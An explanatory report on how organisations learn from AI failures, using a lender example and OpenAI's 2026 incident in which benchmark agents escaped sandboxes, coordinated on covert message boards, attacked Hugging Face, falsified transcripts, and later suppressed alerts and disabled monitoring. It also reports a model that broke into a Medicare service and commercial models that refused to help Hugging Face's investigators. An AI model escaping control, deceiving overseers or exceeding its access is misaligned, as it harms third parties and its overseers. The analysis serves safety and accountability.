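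In a double-loop response, staff would ask why the lender's tests never covered such cases. They might find that the test files all came from approved loans, and that officers had seldom approved anyone with a pay gap. The lender had assumed that future applicants would resemble its past borrowers. Once staff drop that assumption, they can look for faults that nobody has complained about by comparing the test files with all applications and checking for other missing groups, such as people in their first year of self-employment.

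Li and Zhao suggest asking whether the factors an organisation already considers can explain the failure. In their example, a customer-service rule to show empathy before discussing a solution fails with a customer who only wants to know the amount of a refund. If the firm told its AI to show less empathy, the AI would fail the next customer who needs some. The firm would do better to have the AI find out what the customer needs before it replies. Li and Zhao leave this proposal for others to test, and it would not reveal why the firm had overlooked such customers.

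Double-loop learning takes longer, and some failures don't need it. If someone mistyped a threshold and the next check caught it, correcting the number may be enough. Double-loop learning is more worthwhile when a failure gets past several checks or comes back after a repair.

### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

Both happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The company was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out through a shared internal service that supplied them with software, and attacked Hugging Face.

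OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report published with it on 26 August show that staff had several earlier chances to intervene.

| Date | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn what this meant |
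| 27 June | An alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the shared service as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service | Engineers took it offline, preserved its storage, closed the known weaknesses and resumed tests on 7 July |
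| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of the service's credentials | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The July repair was a single-loop response. It closed the route the agents had used, but by 8 July they had found another way onto the internet and were building a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Two groups at OpenAI had noticed a message board before the July repair, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders in charge of the response. The company had the information it needed but did not get it to those leaders.

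Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The agents' later activity inside OpenAI's network triggered the alert on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned the company, which had already replaced two of them. This was how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible, as Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

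Smartmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that when Hugging Face set out to analyse the evidence, the commercial AI models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. It now advises other firms to have such a model tested and ready before they need it.

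### One root cause or several conditions

In root-cause analysis, investigators work backwards from a failure, asking why each step happened, until they reach a cause whose removal would have prevented the rest. The organisation then knows what to fix and who should fix it. But investigators may stop at the first cause they know how to repair, which on 5 July was a flaw in the shared service.

A systems approach looks for several conditions that together made the failure possible. In the Hugging Face case, they involved several organisations:

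- The benchmark contained tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way.
- OpenAI had trained its models to be persistent and, in some settings, to work together.
- The shared service, which another company had developed, had unknown flaws.
- Hugging Face's systems also had flaws, and some of its users' credentials were publicly exposed.
- OpenAI did not run its usual monitors on these tests.

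The conditions behind the incident had existed together for weeks, which makes it hard to accept OpenAI's description of it as the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". OpenAI reports that before the incident its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents had also been leaving one another messages since May. An organisation that dismisses such a combination as bad luck has less reason to look for the next one.

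A systems review can also be too broad. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites a study by Macrae of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. The study identified 24 sources of risk, ranging from technology to organisational culture. The list is useful for designing future systems, but a firm that gave all 24 equal weight would probably fix few of them well.

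Investigators can combine the two approaches by first listing the conditions, then asking which changes would have prevented the harm even if the agents had found a different flaw. At OpenAI, one such change would have been to stop the test on 27 June and allow no similar tests until someone had explained the message board.

### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

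METR's account of the motive also differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI describes the agents' search for solutions to copy as a primary driver of the attack. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, a belief that OpenAI's account also mentions. The difference matters for prevention, because better protection of the answers would not have removed the motive METR describes.

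The researchers' understanding depended on which records they saw. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could miss agents that had helped in other ways. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board, including some from the first set. The researchers then traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The lender could run a similar check by drawing a random sample of refusals from March and seeing whether its list of 40 had missed any.

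In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record. The researchers found only small experiments of this kind, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR says the model made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and might have misled the researchers without their noticing. The researchers checked what they could by hand.

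The researchers couldn't query the internal model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it. This was sensible containment, but it ruled out experiments such as rerunning a decision with one message removed. A firm could keep a sealed copy that named investigators may run in an isolated environment.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six were very similar to ones METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI alone chose the dates the investigation covered, and it could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that fear of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected its judgement while drafting,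 although it stands by its findings.

The largest gap is that the investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned changes, or how training had produced the agents' behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR had itself called for independent root-cause investigations that would cover the role of training. Outsiders have confirmed much of what the agents did, but the public account of what the staff decided comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

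### Blame and accountability

The case for a blame-free review is that people hide mistakes when admitting them is dangerous. Li and Zhao warn that lasting records of who failed can discourage the candour a review depends on. If OpenAI had named and dismissed the staff who gave the advice on 27 June, the next person on call might avoid putting any advice in writing. OpenAI would learn more by asking what those staff knew, what they thought they were allowed to stop, and what they expected to happen if they stopped a test needlessly.

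But a review without accountability can let senior people off too easily, and the people harmed may never get an answer. Voluntary responses are uncommon. Richards and colleagues studied a public database of 962 AI incidents, whose editors began recording official responses in 2023. Only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had one. Incidents with an identifiable developer or user were no more likely to lead to accountability. The database relies mostly on news reports, so it may miss private apologies and compensation.

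An organisation can separate the two tasks. The lender could promise not to discipline staff for honest mistakes they report, while still punishing deliberate concealment. The executive responsible for the lending system would answer to the board and the refused applicants for the conditions in which staff made those mistakes.

Outsiders may still have to enforce accountability. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. The claims were still untested in November.

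California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a $2,500 penalty per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One violation for each of the 80 alleged incidents would bring the penalties to only $400,000. A court could count many more violations, but the changes it ordered would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

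The lawsuit may also affect what companies disclose. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had made only 27 cases public. These were not 80 successful attacks. If a court or regulator penalised companies for the number of incidents they found, companies would have less reason to search their old records. Penalising them for failing to report incidents would give them a better incentive.

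### Which changes reached the decisions behind the failure

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards. It also announced permanent changes to address both how the agents escaped and the decisions that let the tests continue.

| Change | What it addresses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger sandboxes and less internet access | The agents' escape route, and others like it | Agents may find another unknown flaw |
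| Training models to stop when a task is impossible | The search for forbidden ways to finish a task | The training may not carry over to new situations |
| Monitoring the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests | The assumption that internal tests need less protection than public products | Agents may evade or disable the monitors |
| Clearer rules on who must hear of a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart | The decisions in late May, on 27 June and before the restart on 7 July | OpenAI was still developing these rules in August |
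| A pause whenever responders to a severe alert cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false | The advice on 27 June | Responders may misjudge the alert or miss the deadline |

The 30-minute rule is the clearest example of double-loop learning. In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops a test unless staff can show that nothing is wrong.

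OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. A fairer test would use incidents that the engineers had not seen. An alert is also not enough, since there was one on 27 June and the test continued.

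On 20 September, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. In July, OpenAI had taken eleven days to notice that its agents were back on the internet. If the complaint is right, detection had become much faster, but stopping a run was still slow. In August, OpenAI had said it was still building automatic shutdown.

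OpenAI then paused training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. In early October, it reported that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This finding is more worrying than another sandbox flaw because the company now relies heavily on monitors. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November OpenAI said it was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, though this wider coverage helps only if the agents can't switch the monitors off.

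OpenAI did not explain in its August reports why the warning in late May failed to reach the right leaders, or who approved the restart on 7 July and on what evidence. The company said it was still reviewing its response. Without those answers, outsiders can't judge whether the new escalation rules would fix what went wrong.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first saw the attack mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. This changes what investigators should look for, because a tendency in the models could cause harm in any task where an agent gets stuck, not only in systems that share a security flaw.

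### When the affected organisation hears late

A model got stuck in this way on a much more ordinary task. In June 2026, while training an experimental model, OpenAI asked it how much public money the Australian state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model could not find the figure on the website of Medicare's statistics service. According to Smartmania, the model gained access to a non-public part of the service, ran commands, and downloaded internal files and credentials. OpenAI says the model did not reach patient records.

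OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement on the day it found the connection, and told the public a day later. In the Australian case, it published an apology on 28 September and admitted that it should have given the authorities its first findings sooner. On 4 October, it added a fifth institution to the four it had listed. OpenAI is setting up a group of independent Australian experts, who are due by the end of the year to recommend better ways to report incidents and protect government systems.

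Late notice makes an incident more harmful and harder to investigate. The affected organisation can't replace stolen credentials it doesn't know about, and it may delete the logs that would show what the agent did. If an agency keeps its logs for 90 days, a warning on day 100 comes too late to reconstruct the incident fully. Hugging Face had detected the attack itself, so its records and OpenAI's could be compared within days.

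Companies sometimes wait because early findings may be wrong. A false warning can waste another organisation's time and cause alarm. A company can limit this harm by saying what it knows, what it suspects and when it will send an update. The deadline should run from the first credible evidence, not from the end of the investigation.

The lender should also write to its 40 applicants as soon as it confirms the fault. Someone it wrongly refused on 5 March may be about to sign for a more expensive loan elsewhere.

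## How do lessons become lasting capacity, and why are they often lost?

Two years after the pay-gap incident, the lender may have a new supplier, a new head of credit risk and officers who never heard about the 40 refusals. Its protection then depends on the changes it made to how it works. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes organisations as learning when they turn conclusions about the past into routines that guide behaviour. A routine can outlast the people who created it, but it may rest on a wrong conclusion.

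### Drawing conclusions from very few events

Serious incidents are rare, so an organisation has few to learn from. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) discusses two ways round this. An organisation can study each incident more closely, or it can simulate experience it has not had.

The lender could study the pay-gap incident more closely by asking the officers, the refused applicants and the supplier's engineers for separate accounts. It could also simulate experience by working out what would have happened if the woman had complained on 20 April instead of 20 March. Officers were refusing about two people like her a day, so they would have refused about 60 more. This would show the lender how much it had relied on one person to complain. But March and colleagues acknowledge that neither method guarantees that people will even agree on what happened.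 If an officer stops a payment to a stranger's account at the last moment, one manager may conclude that the checks work and another that they nearly failed.

Organisations can also learn false lessons from success. If the lender introduces second reviews just before the economy improves, defaults will fall and the reviews will look effective. Levitt and March call this superstitious learning. They also describe a competency trap, in which an organisation becomes so practised at an inferior method that a better one looks worse at first. Suppose officers need 20 minutes a file with a familiar screen. A new screen takes them 25 minutes in the first week but would take only 15 after a month. If the lender ran a one-week pilot, it would reject the new screen.

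### Do organisations learn more from failure than from success?

The best-known evidence that organisations learn from failure comes from rocket launches. Madsen and Desai studied more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. The researchers estimated that after a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure and 34% of what they had learned from a success. At those rates, 70% of a lesson from failure would remain after three years, compared with 4% of a lesson from success.

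Those numbers may be largely a result of the statistical method. Bennett and Snyder (2017) showed in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* that the usual approach, which predicts each result from an organisation's running totals of successes and failures, can find learning in random data. The reason is easiest to see if you cut a random record after every failure. Each piece then contains some successes followed by one failure, so the failure always comes when the count of successes is highest. The calculation therefore links past successes with a higher risk of failure and past failures with a lower one, even though nobody has learned anything.

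Bennett and Snyder tested the usual method of measuring learning from failure on liver-transplant records in which they had assigned deaths at random. The method still showed hospitals apparently learning from past deaths, and the apparent effect was about twice as large as in the real records. They then applied a method without this flaw to about 111,600 US transplants from 1989 to 2011 and found no direct evidence of learning from failure. After a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher, from a baseline of about 1%.

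Bennett and Snyder acknowledge that this does not refute the rocket study, because individual studies differ in their details. They examined at most the next ten operations, so they could have missed slower improvements. But a firm should not assume that it will retain 89% of what it learns.

Learning is harder with AI than with rocketry. Everyone notices when a rocket explodes, but a lender may never find out that it wrongly refused someone. A supplier can also replace a model every few months, which makes lessons about that model's faults less useful, though lessons about testing and authority should last longer.

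Near misses are easy to ignore, even when the technology stays the same. In 2002, the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulating foam during launch but completed its mission, and NASA did little to investigate. A few months later, foam came off Columbia, and the shuttle was destroyed, killing its crew of seven. The investigation that followed recommended 29 changes. Desai attributes the difference to NASA counting the Atlantis flight as a success, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

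### Why attention to safety fades

Even a serious failure may hold an organisation's attention only for a while. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler developed this idea from NASA's Challenger and Columbia accidents and tested it on drug companies in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*. Of 146 companies, 48 (33%) had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons. Afterwards they applied for fewer patents, ran more drug tests and published more articles connected to new clinical trials, but this extra caution declined over time.

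The University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* lists several causes of forgetting, including staff turnover, reorganisation, new executives, pressure from investors and long periods without a serious error. The study measured what companies paid attention to and did not measure harm to patients. A company might also apply for fewer patents after an error because the error has left it short of money. Still, the pattern suggests that a firm should make permanent changes soon after an incident, while managers are willing to pay for them.

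Turnover alone can erase a lesson that exists only in people's memories. If a quarter of the lender's 30 officers leave each year, only about seven of those present during the pay-gap incident will remain after five years.

### What became of the lessons at Wikimedia

Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, publishes its incident reports and the engineering work that follows. Pope and Sillito (2026) used these records to trace what happened to 1,362 actions that staff proposed in 477 reports from 2015 to 2024.

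For 30% of the actions, the report had no link to further work, though staff may have completed some of these without recording it. Of the 810 tasks that the researchers could follow, engineers had completed 72.6% by spring 2025 and abandoned 10.9%, usually because circumstances had changed. The rest were still open. If the same completion rate applied to all the linked actions, staff completed between 51% and 81% of all the actions they proposed, depending on how many of the unlinked ones they completed.

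Completed tasks from incidents took a median of 68 days to close, compared with 29 days for other changes, and a quarter took more than 447 days. Staff gave these tasks higher priority, but priority had no clear relationship with how long a task stayed open, except for the few most urgent ones, which closed in a median of 12 hours. The changes were often small. More than half were to the files that configure Wikimedia's servers, where the median change was six lines.

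Pope and Sillito read a sample of 33 tasks to find out what had delayed them. Some needed expertise that nobody available had, or needed further investigation before engineers could decide what to change. Others competed with new projects for engineers' time. In several cases, staff did the most urgent part and left the rest, or forgot a task because nobody clearly owned it.

The completion rate does not show whether the changes prevented further incidents. Pope and Sillito followed each change only until engineers added it to the codebase, and did not check whether it reached the live system.

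### What blocked learning at a space research centre

Wikimedia had a list of actions, but some organisations have no regular process for producing one. In *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) found this when they interviewed ten software engineers at a national space research centre. All ten had seen the same kinds of failure recur. In one case, a project manager phoned in distress because a satellite would not start, and the engineer who answered recognised the fault and said it had been fixed three months earlier.

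Half of the engineers said their teams did not write lessons down. Others kept them in meeting notes, a wiki or software records, where colleagues rarely looked. Many relied on the most experienced engineer and went to his office when they got stuck. This worked well while he was there, but one interviewee described a team that changed every six months.

The centre had rules, including a guideline of 150 to 200 pages, but nobody enforced the duty to record failures. Engineers were also short of time, and project funding usually ended before anyone could review what had gone wrong. Some believed that good coding standards made separate reviews unnecessary, even though the failures kept coming back.

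One team had more success. After a problem recurred, it wrote a short guide on what to do and avoid. New staff followed it, and the problem did not return. This is one engineer's recollection, and two of the ten interviewees also co-wrote the paper. But in five further interviews, people at four other organisations described similar obstacles, so the centre is probably not unusual.

### How the lender can make a lesson permanent

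The lender should start by making a permanent test from the 40 applications in the pay-gap incident, with the applicants' names removed, and run every new model on it before release. By the rule of three, a model that passed all 40 could still fail about 7% of such cases, so engineers should add a few hundred variations with different salaries, employers and lengths of leave. The lender should withhold some of the test cases from the supplier, which might otherwise adjust the model to pass just those cases.

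A test only protects people if staff have to run it. The lender had skipped its replay because the supplier called the March update minor, so it is changing its release rule. Software now blocks every update, whatever the supplier calls it, until the test results are on file. Someone outside the team that wants the update must sign any exception, which expires after a week.

If each monthly release takes an analyst two days to test, the lender needs 24 working days a year, or about a tenth of one person's time. The lender should pay for this from the model's running budget, because funding from the incident budget will stop when the incident is closed.

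The test also needs a named owner and a deputy, with a formal handover when either leaves. Once a year, the owner puts the old fault into a copy of the model and checks that the release process stops it, because a task marked as closed doesn't show that the protection still works. If old tests are never retired, they will pile up until staff look for ways to avoid them. The owner may therefore retire a test, but only after explaining in writing why the failure can no longer happen or what else would catch it.

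An organisation can make experiments routine in a similar way. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, set up a programme of rapid randomised tests and reported in 2019 that it had completed ten in the first year. In one, rewording an on-screen prompt led doctors to prescribe more stop-smoking medication. In another, changing a few sentences in a telephone script shortened calls and led more patients to book annual check-ups.

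These tests compared prompts and phone calls, not AI systems, and a prescription does not prove that a patient stopped smoking. The lender would also have to wait longer to see defaults than a hospital waits to see bookings. But a permanent team could begin its next test without first finding staff and money.

### Which incidents must a company report?

The supplier may have sent the faulty update to other lenders, who could be refusing the same kinds of applicants. An early warning would help them, but the law requires reports only of certain events. The table uses the definitions that Sidhu and colleagues compare. New York's deadline is the one the governor's office announced when the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

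| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Failures that someone stopped before they did harm |
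| California's SB 53, for developers of the most advanced models | Loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make it work), if this causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Theft or loss of control that injures nobody |
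| New York's RAISE Act | The same events as in California | 72 hours | The same |

California's deception clause is the only one in the table that clearly covers an event before it does harm. It applies if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The clause excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered only incidents linked to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

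Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the clause on loss of control would not have covered the attack. The deception clause might have covered it, but only if the agents' behaviour met all of that clause's conditions. At the lender, the pay-gap refusals could count as a serious incident in the EU if they broke discrimination law, but a payment that an officer stopped before it reached a stranger's account would not.

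Sidhu and colleagues cite a proposal to make companies report all incidents and near misses. This would reveal problems that look trivial in one company but affect many. It could also overwhelm the authorities. If 1,000 companies each reported 50 near misses a year and an official spent an hour on each, this would take about 30 full-time staff. The law could instead require companies to report only serious incidents, and they could report near misses voluntarily to a system used to find patterns.

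Deadlines do not guarantee prompt reports either. US drug companies have 15 days to tell the regulator about serious side effects. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an analysis of more than 1.6 million such reports, which found that the longer a report was overdue, the more likely it was to involve a death.

### What AI can borrow from aviation

The AI Incident Database, the public collection that Richards and colleagues studied, is meant to help developers avoid one another's mistakes, as aviation databases do. But the news stories it relies on seldom contain the model version, test results or logs that another developer would need. Its editors also use several classification schemes but have not applied any of them to every incident, so a search for similar failures can miss some.

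In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board sends specialist investigators to accidents and publishes detailed findings. Pilots and others can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which removes names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally will not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

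The separation matters because pilots can report a mistake to NASA, which does not punish them, without admitting it to the body that enforces the rules. An AI scheme would need a similarly independent recipient. It would also have to offer people something they value, since a loan officer has no pilot's licence to protect. Because AI failures occur in many industries, the recipient would need experts in lending and medicine as well as in software.

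### Liability and secrecy

A company may not report a problem because the report could be used against it in a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI. One remedy is to stop courts from using certain safety reports as evidence. A 2005 US law does this for much of the analysis that hospitals send to approved patient safety organisations. Patients can still use their ordinary medical records in court. A similar rule for AI could protect the lender's report on the pay-gap fault, while the refused applicants would keep their right to see the records of their own cases.

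Companies also want to protect trade secrets and security details. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, which should make developers more willing to include technical information. But other firms cannot learn from reports that only the state sees, so it has to publish enough for them to act on.

The lender can act without waiting for a public scheme. It can send the supplier a short warning with invented applications that reproduce the fault, so that it doesn't share any customer's file. Its contract can require the supplier to pass such warnings within two days to every other lender it supplies, without naming the lender that sent them. Those lenders can then add the invented applications to their own permanent tests.
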